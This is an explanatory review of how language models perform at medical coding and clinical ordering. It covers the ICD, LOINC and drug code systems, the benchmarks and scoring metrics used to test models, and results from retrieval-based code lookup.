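# Retrieval and Tool Use in Language-Model Medical Coding and Clinical Ordering

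## Clinical codes and orders as choices among thousands of options

Medical coding translates a patient's record into entries from official lists. A physician documents a hospital stay in ordinary clinical prose. A coder, usually a specialist who trained for several months to earn a certificate, then reads the record and reports alphanumeric codes for the diagnoses and procedures in it. Hospitals bill with these codes, and researchers and governments rely on them for medical studies and health policy (Gan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing LLM Medical Coding with Structured External Knowledge*). *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about 30 minutes for a professional to code an average inpatient case, and some hospitals have had backlogs of more than a year.

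Ordering is a similar task. A physician who wants a blood test, a scan or a drug has to find the right entry in the hospital's list of what it can provide, which is also long. Since about 2023, researchers have tried large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on both coding and ordering. A model can read a record and write out codes or orders in seconds. The task is hard because the answer space, meaning the full set of answers a system may give, is so large. The US list of diagnoses has more than 74,000 entries, while a multiple-choice medical exam offers four or five options per question.

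### How a diagnosis code is built

That list is ICD-10-CM, the American adaptation of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. Its publishers are CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, and NCHS, the federal health statistics center. The edition in force since October 1, 2026 has 74,879 codes in 22 chapters, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* (2027). The previous classification, ICD-9-CM, had roughly 14,000. Research papers usually round the ICD-10-CM total to 70,000.

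A code has three to seven characters. The first three give the category, such as A00 for cholera. Characters after the decimal point add cause, body site or severity, so A00.0 is cholera caused by one particular strain. Some codes also need a seventh character, which often records the stage of care. S03.4xxA is a jaw sprain at the initial encounter, and the two x's fill the empty fifth and sixth places so that the A lands in the seventh. Without the A, the code is invalid. Hospitals may report only complete codes, not categories that have subdivisions.

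Much of the list's length comes from combinations of this sort. ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*, a notice from a professional association for clinical documentation specialists, lists some of the year's 190 additions. Twelve of them cover poisoning by alkenes, a group of industrial chemicals, with a separate code for each of four intents (accident, self-harm, assault, undetermined) at each of three stages of care. Plantar fasciitis now has one code for the right foot, one for the left, and one for a foot the record does not identify.

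Coders do not memorize any of this. They work from three documents.

The alphabetical index maps clinical terms and synonyms to candidate codes. Motzfeldt and colleagues counted 39 occurrences of "sepsis" across several chapters of the classification, so finding the right code by working down from the top of the hierarchy would be hard. The index entry for sepsis branches by context, so "anthrax" leads to A22.7 and "postprocedural" to T81.44. The index also lists a default code beside the main term, which the coder uses if a physician writes only "appendicitis".

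The tabular list contains the code hierarchy, with notes on how to use each code. Coders have to check it because the index often gives only part of a code (T81.44 still needs its seventh character). Inclusion terms list conditions that belong under a code. An Excludes1 note marks two codes that a coder should not report together, while an Excludes2 note marks a condition that the code does not cover but that the same patient may also have. "Code first" and "use additional code" notes show which codes to pair and in what order. For dementia in Parkinson's disease, for example, the Parkinson's code comes before the dementia code.

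Coders have to interpret these notes. CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026) give the example of F45.8, a code for certain psychosomatic disorders, which has an Excludes1 note against G47.63, sleep-related teeth grinding. For a patient who only grinds their teeth, the coder picks one of the two. But F45.8 also covers psychogenic menstrual pain, and a patient who has that and also grinds their teeth at night gets both codes because the two problems are unrelated.

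The guidelines, 121 pages in the current edition, contain the rules that do not fit beside any single code. Federal law (HIPAA) requires coders to follow them, but the classification's own notes take precedence where the two differ. The guidelines cover general conventions, rules for particular chapters, the choice of a principal diagnosis, and outpatient care. A coder could not guess some of these rules from the code titles. If a physician still calls a diagnosis "probable" when a hospital inpatient is discharged, coders generally code it as if it were established, but they do not do this for outpatients. They report HIV only when it is confirmed, even for inpatients. Another rule, which Gan and colleagues use as an illustration, bars coders from using the code for a raised blood pressure reading once the physician has diagnosed hypertension.

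Under the official procedure, a coder finds the term in the alphabetical index, then verifies the code in the tabular list, reading the notes in both. The lists and rules change every October, so a model that learned them in an earlier year uses outdated versions.

### Procedures, laboratory tests and drugs

Hospitals report inpatient procedures in a separate system, ICD-10-PCS, which works differently from the ICD-10 diagnosis list. Each code has seven characters, and the coder takes each one from a table. In XW0U3CC, which CMS added for October 2026, X means new technology, W anatomical regions, 0 introducing a substance, U joints, 3 a route through the skin, C a bone-growth protein on a collagen scaffold, and the final C the batch of new technologies the code belongs to. A 4 in place of the 3 would mean that the surgeon used an endoscope. CMS's *Errata* to the 2027 edition gives a total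 of 79,258 codes, of which 68,493 are medical and surgical.

Laboratory tests are coded with LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes), which the Regenstrief Institute in Indiana maintains and updates twice a year. It has more than 112,000 concepts, according to Regenstrief Institute's *LOINC version 2.83 enhances global health data exchange* (2026). These include clinical observations and document types as well as laboratory tests. The distinctions between codes can be very fine. The institute is steering users of its drug-testing codes away from vague labels such as "screen" and "confirm" and toward codes that name the analytical method, so one substance may have separate codes for an immunoassay and for mass spectrometry.

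Two drug coding systems are in common use, and they differ in how much detail they record. The Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification (ATC) sorts active substances into 14 main groups and then through four further levels, according to the WHO Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology's *ATC/DDD Index 2026* (2026). ATC codes do not include the dose. A glossary entry, *ATC Code (WHO Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification)* (2026), traces ibuprofen from M (musculoskeletal system) to M01 (anti-inflammatory and antirheumatic products), M01A (the non-steroidal products in that group) and eventually M01AE01 (ibuprofen itself).

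RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, is more specific than ATC. Its standard unit is the clinical drug, which combines an ingredient, a strength and a dose form. NDCList's *RxNorm Semantic Concepts Index*, for example, lists "finerenone 40 MG Oral Tablet". In June 2026 the National Library of Medicine (2026) counted 17,563 clinical drugs and another 9,695 branded ones. Its *RxNorm Current Prescribable Content Release Notes* (2026) list 12,055 clinical drugs in the subset that US physicians can currently prescribe. A test that accepts an ATC code therefore requires less of a model than a real prescription requires of a physician, who must also choose the strength and form.

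Physicians order from a catalogue in their hospital's electronic health record, which differs somewhat from all of these lists. It contains everything that staff can order there, such as blood tests, scans, drugs in particular doses, consultations and nursing instructions. Each hospital builds and names its own catalogue, and only some entries have a LOINC or RxNorm code behind them. LOINC may appear many times in a model's training text, but a particular hospital's catalogue probably doesn't appear at all, so the model can choose from that catalogue reliably only if someone supplies the entries.

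### Naming and deciding

Two quite different tasks can end in the same code, and the literature often runs them together.

In naming, someone has already decided what the patient has or needs, and the task is to find its code. Hospital coders are required to work this way. CMS and NCHS base code assignment on the provider's statement that a condition exists, whatever clinical criteria the provider used, so a coder who thinks the laboratory results look too mild for sepsis may not drop the sepsis code. If the documentation conflicts, the coder asks the provider. A physician who has decided on a complete blood count and is looking for it in the order catalogue is also naming.

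When deciding, the system must judge which diagnosis, test or drug is right for the patient. *CliBench* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of four such tasks built from real hospital admissions, in which the model chooses diagnoses from ICD-10-CM, procedures from ICD-10-PCS, laboratory tests from LOINC and prescriptions from ATC. For diagnoses, the model gets the patient's history and the laboratory and radiology results. For the other three tasks, it gets only what the staff knew at admission and must predict the first batch of orders. Ma and colleagues stopped at the first batch because later orders depend on the results of earlier ones, and the records show only the path the clinicians took.

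When a benchmark scores a model's orders against what clinicians ordered, a sensible test that no clinician ordered counts as a mistake. Medical coding has a firmer standard because a written rule often determines the correct code, although experienced coders still disagree over many charts.

The two tasks overlap. A coder has to judge which of the many conditions in a long record are worth reporting. Ma and colleagues let a model answer in plain words, and their software then matched the answer to the code with the closest definition. This matching is a naming task, so an answer scored as wrong may come from a poor clinical judgment or a poor match.

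Coding and ordering are worth separating because lookup should help them in different ways. The answer to a coding task is in the code book, so a model that can search the book can look it up directly. Code books don't contain advice on which test a feverish patient needs, so a search to help with ordering would have to return something else, such as a treatment guideline or the records of similar patients. Scores from the two kinds of study are not comparable, even though both may use ICD-10-CM codes and records from the same hospital.

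### Prompting, retrieval, function calling and agents

Ma and colleagues tested their models with zero-shot prompting, which means asking a model to do a task from instructions alone, without examples, search or tools. Any information a model had about a code therefore came from its training.

In retrieval augmentation, software searches an outside source, such as the alphabetical index, and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. The result is often a shortlist of candidate codes or orders from which the model chooses.

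In function calling, a model writes a structured request, such as one for a patient's latest potassium result, and another program carries it out and returns the answer. Requests to health records often follow FHIR, the standard format and interface for reading and writing the data.

An agent works in several steps, calling tools or other models and using the results. In Motzfeldt and colleagues' system, the four "agents" are one language model run in a fixed order with different instructions each time. Other researchers use the word for a model that picks its own next step, so it is hard to tell from the label how much freedom a system has.

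### How researchers score the answers

Researchers compare a system's output with reference codes, which people assigned to the same record. Precision is the share of the system's codes that are correct. Recall is the share of the reference codes that the system found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

An invented discharge note has four reference codes: J18.9 (pneumonia), I10 (high blood pressure), E03.9 (underactive thyroid) and N17.9 (acute kidney failure). A system returns five codes: J18.9, I10, E03.9, N18.9 (chronic kidney disease) and R05.9 (cough). Three of the five are correct, so precision is 0.60. Those three are among four reference codes, so recall is 0.75, and F1 is 0.67. Confusing acute with chronic kidney disease counts as two errors, one for the wrong code added and one for the correct code missed. R05.9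 is an error because coders leave out symptoms that routinely accompany a diagnosis they have already coded.

Micro-F1 pools every code in every record before computing F1, so common codes dominate. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual codes, so a code that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a thousand times. Suppose 100 notes have one reference code each, with I10 (hypertension) in 98 of them and A22.7 (anthrax sepsis) in the other two. A system that assigns only I10 to every note has a micro-F1 of 0.98 but a macro-F1 of about 0.49, because its F1 is nearly 1 for hypertension and 0 for anthrax sepsis.

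Macro-F1 also depends on which codes are averaged. The discharge-note example has six distinct codes, made up of the four reference codes and the system's two wrong ones. Three score 1 and three score 0, so macro-F1 is 0.50. Averaging over only the reference codes would give 0.75 for the same output, so comparing macro scores between papers is risky when they may have averaged over different sets of codes.

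Recall at k measures the search step alone, as the share of correct answers that appear among the first k results. If a search based on a discharge note returns three of the four reference codes in its first ten results and the fourth, acute kidney failure, in 34th place, recall at 10 is 0.75 and recall at 50 is 1.0. A model that must choose from the first k results cannot exceed that recall, so a model given only the first ten here cannot report the kidney failure, however well it reads the note.

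All of these scores are stricter when more of the code has to match. Ma and colleagues score diagnoses at five levels, from the chapter down to the full code. Picking the right chapter out of 21 is far easier than picking the right category group out of 283, and picking the full code is harder still.

### The MIMIC and MDACE records

Most public research on these tasks uses data from a single hospital. MIMIC is a series of databases of de-identified patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, open to researchers who accept a data use agreement. MIMIC-III holds records of intensive care patients, and MIMIC-IV covers the whole hospital from 2008 to 2019. The notes can be up to 8,500 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads). They come with the codes that the hospital assigned, but these codes are noisy and aren't linked to the sentences that justify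 them.

MDACE addresses both problems on a much smaller scale. Professional coders assigned new codes to 302 inpatient charts and 52 professional-fee charts (used to bill for a physician's own services) from MIMIC-III, and marked the passages that support them. The dataset contains about 4,000 links between a code and its evidence in discharge summaries, physician notes and radiology reports. It includes only around 1,000 distinct diagnosis codes, so it leaves nearly all of ICD-10-CM untested.

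The MDACE coders followed guidelines from before 2022. Gan and colleagues therefore had a certified coder redo the test portion under the April 2025 rules, and released the result as MDACE-2025. The new version also records the order of the codes, which the original left out. Hospitals need this order for payment because the principal diagnosis has to come first.

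## What models get wrong when they answer from memory

The simplest way to test a model's memory for codes is to give it the standard description of a code and ask for the code itself, with no patient record to read or diagnosis to make. *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) tested each model this way on the distinct billing codes that the Mount Sinai Health System in New York had used over twelve months. There were 27,320 codes: 7,697 from the old ICD-9-CM, 15,950 from ICD-10-CM and 3,673 from CPT (Current Procedural Terminology), the system that US physicians use to bill for their services.

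Soroush and colleagues ran the models on December 26 and 27, 2023. No model got half of the codes right in any system.

| Model | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 45.9% | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023 version) | 28.9% | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.7% | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

These models are long out of date, but later tests find the same kinds of error. GPT-4 gave a wrong ICD-10-CM code 10,492 times. Of those wrong answers, 18.5% were codes that do not exist (about one in eight of all its ICD-10-CM answers), 12.7% were real codes too general to bill, and 68.8% were valid, billable codes for something else. Billing software can catch invented or overly general codes by checking them against the official list, but that check misses valid codes for the wrong condition.

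Many of the wrong answers were close to the correct code. In 42% of GPT-4's ICD-10-CM errors, exactly the first three characters were right, so the category was correct but the detail was wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to repeat the same few codes. It gave each wrong ICD-10-CM code 94 times on average, compared with fewer than four times for GPT-4. For nearly every model, the most repeated wrong CPT code was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins. Soroush and colleagues found no pattern behind the repeated codes.

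The percentages in the table weight every code equally, however rarely the hospital uses it. Soroush and colleagues also drew 200 codes from each system, with common codes more likely to be picked. On these samples, GPT-4 got 78.5% of ICD-9-CM, 75.5% of ICD-10-CM and 83.5% of CPT codes right. These figures are closer to what a coder would see on an ordinary day, but GPT-4 still missed about a quarter of the ICD-10-CM codes after reading their exact descriptions.

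### CliBench: four decisions, scored level by level

Ma and colleagues' CliBench tests models on patient cases, with roughly 1,000 hospital admissions for each of its four tasks. The reference answers for an average admission are 13 diagnoses, 2 procedures, 47 laboratory tests or 18 drugs, depending on the task. The version of GPT-4o available on May 25, 2024 had the best scores for exact diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. The table lists its zero-shot F1 scores out of 100, with the number of options at each level in parentheses.

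| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses (ICD-10-CM) | 73.2 (21) | 55.3 (283) | 42.0 (1,910) | 32.1 (12,053) | 27.6 (94,739) |
| Procedures (ICD-10-PCS) | 29.8 (18) | 15.2 (113) | 6.9 (881) | 0.7 (85,257) | none |
| Laboratory tests (LOINC) | 99.9 (2) | 76.4 (5) | 48.6 (376) | 17.2 (561) | none |
| Prescriptions (ATC) | 77.1 (14) | 74.5 (17) | 55.2 (83) | 47.4 (182) | none |

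For diagnoses, the levels run from the chapter (such as endocrine diseases) to the category group (diabetes), then through two finer steps to the full code (such as diabetes due to another condition, with hyperosmolarity and coma). The last level has 94,739 options, more than the number of billable codes, probably because the count includes headings. GPT-4o's score drops at every step, with the largest drop, 18 points, between chapter and category group.

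Models make errors much earlier in procedure codes. The first character of an ICD-10-PCS code gives only the broad section, such as imaging or surgery, yet GPT-4o scored only 29.8 when choosing among 18 sections. Only about a fifth of the sections it predicted matched one in the record. The benchmark may account for some of these errors, because its reference answers are the first procedures that staff ordered within a day of admission, so a sensible procedure for day three counts as a mistake. At the full seven characters, every model scored below 1.

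The high laboratory scores on the left of the table mean little, because a model choosing between two options will almost always be right when the average patient has 47 tests. The score for individual tests is 17.2. Poor recall of LOINC codes cannot explain this low score, since the prompt asked for test names in plain words and the matching software supplied the codes. The model may have chosen different tests from the clinicians, or the software may have matched a name to the wrong entry. Panels are another likely cause. A "complete blood count" returns a dozen or so measurements, and if the record lists each under its own LOINC code, a model that names the panel matches one at most.

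Models score best on prescriptions, but this task also covers only part of the code. Ma and colleagues score the first four of ATC's five levels, down to the chemical subgroup, so ibuprofen and naproxen count as the same answer.

Bigger models did better on only some tasks. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) raised Llama 3's score for exact diagnoses from 8.4 to 20.2 and for prescriptions from 39.6 to 45.2. Its laboratory score fell from 18.8 to 15.1, and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters had the highest laboratory score, 21.8. Ma and colleagues suggest that training text contains less about procedures and laboratory orders than about diseases and drugs. One would also expect this pattern if the matching step or the habits of one hospital's staff limited the scores. Ma and colleagues warn that matching errors make CliBench unsuitable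 for judging small differences between models.

### Zero-shot results from 2025 and 2026

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did not consistently code better than other models in *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, a July 2025 study by Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues. The researchers removed the primary diagnosis from the discharge summaries of 300 MIMIC-IV patients, pasted the rest into five public chatbots, and asked for that diagnosis and its ICD-9 codes. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, matched the diagnosis for 90% of patients but got the code right for only 45.3%. The corresponding figures were 85% and 40.3% for DeepSeek-R1, the other reasoning model. Among the non-reasoning models, they were 85% and 42.7% for Llama 3.1, 84.7% and 40.7% for ChatGPT-4, and 79% and 14.7% for Gemini 1.5.

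The models scored far lower on codes than on diagnoses, with an F1 for codes of 12.2 out of 100 for o3 and 8.3 for Llama 3.1. The standard for diagnoses was looser, though, because software accepted any wording that was similar enough in meaning. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two models, but their main test could not have found one. It compared each pair of models on only three scores, one per task, and the lowest possible p-value with so few scores is 0.25. The study does not settle whether reasoning helps.

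The prompt can affect coding performance more than the choice of model. Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, tested 2024-era models on 120 outpatient notes that experts had coded twice. With a one-line prompt, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 43.0, ahead of Llama 3.1 405B at 35.3. Detailed instructions and a request to reason step by step raised the F1 of the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 39.8 to 55.6, but lowered that of the smaller Claude 3 Haiku from 41.6 to 27.2.

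Small open models barely work without training for the task. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and asked for every code. Its zero-shot micro-F1 was 0.6 out of 100, partly because the model often put its codes outside the required format and the scoring software discarded them. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) report that a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, scored 18.0 for ICD-10-CM and 19.3 for CPT on synthetic notes, and that fine-tuning raised both scores above 70.

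The most recent figures for frontier models come from Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026), a leaderboard for ICD-10-CM coding whose 2,755 samples use de-identified patient records. On October 29, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 63.57% accuracy, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 59.06% and Gemini 4 Argon at 58.80%. Most leading models scored 49–53% earlier in the year, according to a summary of Krishnan's *Measuring Healthcare AI Where It Actually Works*, the company's post introducing the test. Scores are rising, but the best of these models still gets more than a third of the test wrong. It is unclear whether the models could consult reference material, so these results may overstate how well they code from memory.

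### Why codes are hard to remember

Medical codes are hard to learn from text. The word "pneumonia" appears in millions of sentences about the disease, while one of its codes, J18.9, appears mostly in lists next to its description. The codes for hypertensive heart disease with and without heart failure, I11.0 and I11.9, differ by only one character. Models also read codes as tokens, which can span several characters. Soroush and colleagues point out that the software that splits text into tokens ignores the structure of a code, so the breaks may not fall where the category ends and the detail begins.

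Soroush and colleagues found that models did better on codes that Mount Sinai used often, and they suspect that those codes are also more common in training text. Many codes are rare. The hospital used 15,950 different ICD-10-CM codes in a year, a fraction of the full list, and half of those appeared nine times or fewer. Models also did worse on longer codes, and for ICD-10-CM, length was the strongest predictor of failure. This may be why most of the models did better on ICD-9-CM, which has shorter codes and was in use for decades, even though US hospitals stopped billing with it in 2015.

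Older coding software scores every code on a fixed list, including rare ones. A language model has to produce codes without such a list, and Wang and colleagues point out that it can leave out a rare code even when the note contains evidence for it.

Yearly revisions to the code sets leave models with outdated codes. In research, they can also lower the score of a model that has learned the current edition, because the reference codes may be ones a hospital assigned a decade ago.

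Some errors come from mixing up code systems. In *AI-Driven Dental Procedure Coding*, a zero-shot model asked for dental procedure codes often added diagnoses, such as gum disease, from a different dental vocabulary.

### Which errors a lookup could mend

CliBench's published sample outputs include both kinds of failure for a patient whose lung cancer had spread to the hip bone. Mistral Instruct v0.3, a 7-billion-parameter model, correctly wrote "metastatic lung adenocarcinoma" but gave it the code C74.9, which belongs to the adrenal gland. For cancer pain it wrote R36.10, which does not exist (R36 covers discharge from the urethra). Llama 3 70B correctly linked the hip pain to the cancer but gave the code for a fractured shin bone. In each case the model worded the diagnosis correctly, so searching the alphabetical index for those words could have led to the right code.

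The same Mistral output suggested investigating stage 5 chronic kidney disease, citing a creatinine level of 0.8 mg/dL, which is normal. The code it gave for the disease, N18.39, is also invented. A lookup would have replaced it with the correct code, N18.5, but the patient showed no sign of the disease.

Showing a model both code descriptions may be enough to correct a near miss, such as I11.0 for I11.9, provided it has noticed whether the note mentions heart failure. When Yuan and colleagues forgave errors within two levels of the exact code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 43.0 to 53.8. Near misses therefore account for about 11 of the 57 points it lost, which gives a rough idea of how much showing descriptions could recover. The other 46 include codes from the wrong family, such as C74.9, which a search could fix, and conditions the model overlooked or should not have reported, which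 a search could not fix.

Correcting other mistakes requires the coding guidelines. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues found that "general symptoms" was among the ten most frequent code categories for all three non-reasoning models, but not in the hospital's own coding. The rule to leave out routine symptoms is in the guidelines, so a search of the code list alone would not find it. In *KREL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also treat the missing rules as a separate problem from the size of the list.

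*Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* found a similar pattern when GPT-5 assigned German procedure codes to reports of operations on a type of brain tumor. Giving the model the whole code catalogue reduced invented codes and total mistakes, but it did not increase the number of correctly coded cases. Detailed coding rules and sample phrases each increased that number.

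Recalling codes may not be the main obstacle in ordering. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared models with physicians on about 150 primary care cases, with all answers in free text. On an exploratory 100-point scale, Claude Opus scored 90.3 for its choice of tests and examinations and 86.6 for initial treatment, while the physicians scored 66.9 and 61.2. These scores measure the quality of a plan, whereas CliBench measures how often a model's choices match those of staff at one Boston hospital. CliBench's low ordering scores from 2024 are therefore weak evidence of poor clinical judgment in current models.

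## Looking up a shortlist before choosing a code

The simplest lookup systems help a model that words a diagnosis correctly but attaches the wrong code. The model describes the condition, software searches the code list for similar entries, and the model chooses a code from the few results. Four research groups have published tests of this method since 2024. Their gains range from under 3 percentage points to 94, largely because the groups gave their systems very different things to code.

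### How the lookup works

Suppose a discharge note says "acute on chronic HFrEF". HFrEF stands for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, which means the heart pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. ICD-10-CM uses an older name for the condition, systolic heart failure, so a search of the code titles for "HFrEF" would find nothing.

The language model first rewrites the note's wording as a plain description, "acute on chronic systolic heart failure". A separate embedding model then converts that description into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Embedding models learn to give similar coordinates to texts with similar meanings. OpenAI's popular text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072 numbers per text.

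The software has already computed a vector for every entry in the code list. It now measures how close each one lies to the vector of the description, usually by cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, while |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. With two numbers instead of 3,072, a description at (0.8, 0.6) and a code title at (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, since both vectors have a length of 1. A title at (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. For a large index, the software often saves time by following links between neighboring entries instead of checking every one, so it occasionally misses a close match.

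The search returns the k closest entries. For the heart failure note, these might include I50.23 (acute on chronic systolic heart failure), I50.21 (acute systolic), I50.22 (chronic systolic) and I50.33 (acute on chronic diastolic). The language model compares the titles with the description and picks I50.23, without relying on learned meanings for the fourth and fifth characters.

A hospital note may cover a dozen diagnoses, so if a system searches with the whole note instead of a description, the single vector for all of them lies close to none in particular. Sarvari, Al-fagih and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, make this argument about a sister tool that searches treatment guidelines, where embedding an entire case can bury the fine clinical detail. Puts, Zegers and colleagues (2025), in *Developing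 an ICD-10 Coding Assistant*, measured the effect of the description on its own. When GPT-4 wrote a code description before the search, the share of diagnosis codes that the search missed fell from 42.1% to 37.1%.

Lookup also removes two problems with coding from memory. A system that can answer only from the list cannot invent a code, and when the list changes in October, a hospital can rebuild the index without retraining the model. Sarvari and colleagues add that the same software can serve another code system if someone swaps the database. Ruling out invented codes would not have prevented most of GPT-4's ICD-10-CM errors in Soroush and colleagues' test, because they were real codes for something else, and a shortlist contains many such codes.

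### The ceiling that the search sets

The search can fail to fetch the right code, or the model can pass over it. If the model has to answer from the shortlist, its accuracy is the product of two rates:

accuracy = recall at k × share of correct choices when the shortlist contains the right code

If the search puts the right code among its first ten results for 85% of conditions, and the model picks it 90% of the time when it is there, accuracy is 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%. Out of 1,000 conditions, the search misses the right code for 150, and the model chooses the wrong code for 85 of the remaining 850. A model that always chose correctly from the results would reach 85%, so a better model could add at most 8.5 points. A perfect search would add 13.5 points if the model still picked the right code 90% of the time.

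A longer shortlist can raise recall but make the model less likely to choose the correct code when it is listed. If 50 results raise recall to 92%, but the extra near-identical titles lower the rate of correct choices to 80%, accuracy falls to 73.6%.

For a whole patient record, the product needs a third factor, because the model must first identify each condition. If it identifies 80% of the conditions that a coder would report, the system finds 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 61.2% of the reference codes. The formula ignores conditions that the model codes but a coder would leave out. It also assumes that the model chooses only from the shortlist. A model that may add codes from memory can find some that the shortlist missed, but it can also invent codes again.

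### Searching for a code by its own title

*Large Language Models are Good Medical Coders, if Provided with Tools* (Kwan, 2024) responds to Soroush and colleagues. Asked for the ICD-10-CM codes of 100 conditions, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 6 right from memory and all 100 with a lookup. This is the most dramatic result in this literature, but it comes from the easiest test.

Kwan adapted the design from Infer-Retrieve-Rank, a general method for sorting text into very large sets of labels. Each input was already a single term, so the model did not need to write a description. The search used ColBERT-V2, which compares texts word by word using a separate vector for each word, whereas the embedding models described above represent each text as one vector. ColBERT-V2 fetched 15 codes per term, and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose among them.

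In the journal version of the study, *Enhancing the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Medical Coding*, Kwan, Chen and Cheung (2026) report that they drew their 100 test terms at random from the government's 2022 file of ICD-10-CM codes. They built the search index from official ICD-10-CM data too. One test term was "Other specified fracture of right acetabulum, initial encounter for open fracture", the official wording for S32.491B. Clinicians don't write diagnoses that way. A query like this is a copy or near copy of the entry the search has to find, so a text editor's find function should do about as well.

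Kwan and colleagues also did not report how often the first of the 15 results was already the right one, so it is unclear how much GPT-3.5 Turbo contributed. If the first result was nearly always right, the model contributed little.

The starting point of 6% is also unusually low. Soroush and colleagues had measured 18.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ICD-10-CM codes that a hospital system used in a year. A random draw from the entire list gives more weight to rarely used codes. Of the 14 examples that Kwan prints, 12 are from the chapters on injuries, poisonings and complications of treatment, where codes tend to be long. Current models recall more codes than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, so the same experiment would probably show a smaller gain today.

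Kwan and colleagues write that they counted a match when the main part of the code, before any subdivisions, agreed with the reference. Taken literally, this rule would accept codes with the wrong subdivisions, but their examples suggest they scored more strictly. They marked S62.002A wrong where the reference was S62.036A, a code in the same category. Kwan concedes in the 2024 paper that a perfect score "raises questions about the diversity and complexity of the test set."

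### How much the model adds to the search

A more informative test compares the model with the search engine alone. De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, using ICPC-2, the International Classification of Primary Care, which family doctors use in many countries. ICPC-2 has only about 1,300 categories, including codes for complaints that never become a diagnosis, such as A03 for fever.

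Experienced coders marked which codes fit each of 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions that people had typed into an ICPC-2 search engine. The search index held 73,563 phrases, including slang and acronyms, an average of more than 50 per category. For "dor coluna" (back pain), the search returned a ranked list of phrases such as "dor lombar" and "dor nas costas", each with its code, and nearly all the codes were L02 or L03. The prompt instructed the model to return one code, or an empty answer if nothing on the list fit.

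Without the list, GPT-4o had an F1 of 42.7 out of 100. Taking the first search result every time, with no language model choosing at all, scored 80.4. The best of the 33 models reached 87.4, and 28 of them beat the first result at their best list length. The full scores are in an earlier version of the study, de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*. A few of them show the spread:

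| Model | 10 results | 50 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 85.6 | 86.7 | 87.4 |
| o3 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.5 | 79.9 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 51.2 | 34.7 | 13.1 |

Most of the improvement over coding from memory therefore came from the search. GPT-4o nearly doubled its score when it got the list, but with ten results it did worse than a rule that always takes the top result. It often left the answer blank even when the list contained a suitable code.

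These F1 scores look higher than the corresponding accuracy. The first-result rule always gives an answer, so its F1 of 80.4 converts exactly to 294 correct expressions out of 437, or 67%. By the same conversion, o3 with ten results gets at most 77% correct. So on short phrases with a small answer space, a strong model adds up to ten percentage points to the accuracy of a good search engine alone.

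Longer lists made little difference to the large models. Increasing the list from 10 results to 200 only reduced the share of lists with no relevant code from 16% to 13%, so the models had little to gain. Longer lists hurt small models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the last row lost three quarters of its score between 10 and 100 results, even though the text still fit within its input limit.

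Because the ten results included no relevant code for 16% of the expressions, no model could pick a correct code from the list for more than 84%. To estimate how much a better search would help, the researchers rescored the models on only the expressions whose list contained a relevant code. Scores rose by about 4% at most. That estimate is probably too low, because a blank answer is not counted as an error when the list has no relevant code. Many of the search's failures were therefore already left out of the score, and removing them changes little.

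No search engine could fix some of those failures. In 49% of the wrong answers, the list contained a relevant code but the model chose another. In 35%, the expression was too vague to have a code, but the model supplied one anyway. For example, "inguinal" names a region of the body but no complaint. In the remaining 16%, a relevant code existed but the search had not found it. Models rarely left the answer blank, although they were allowed to. This matters more in practice, where a coder who sees a plausible code has no sign that the list was bad.

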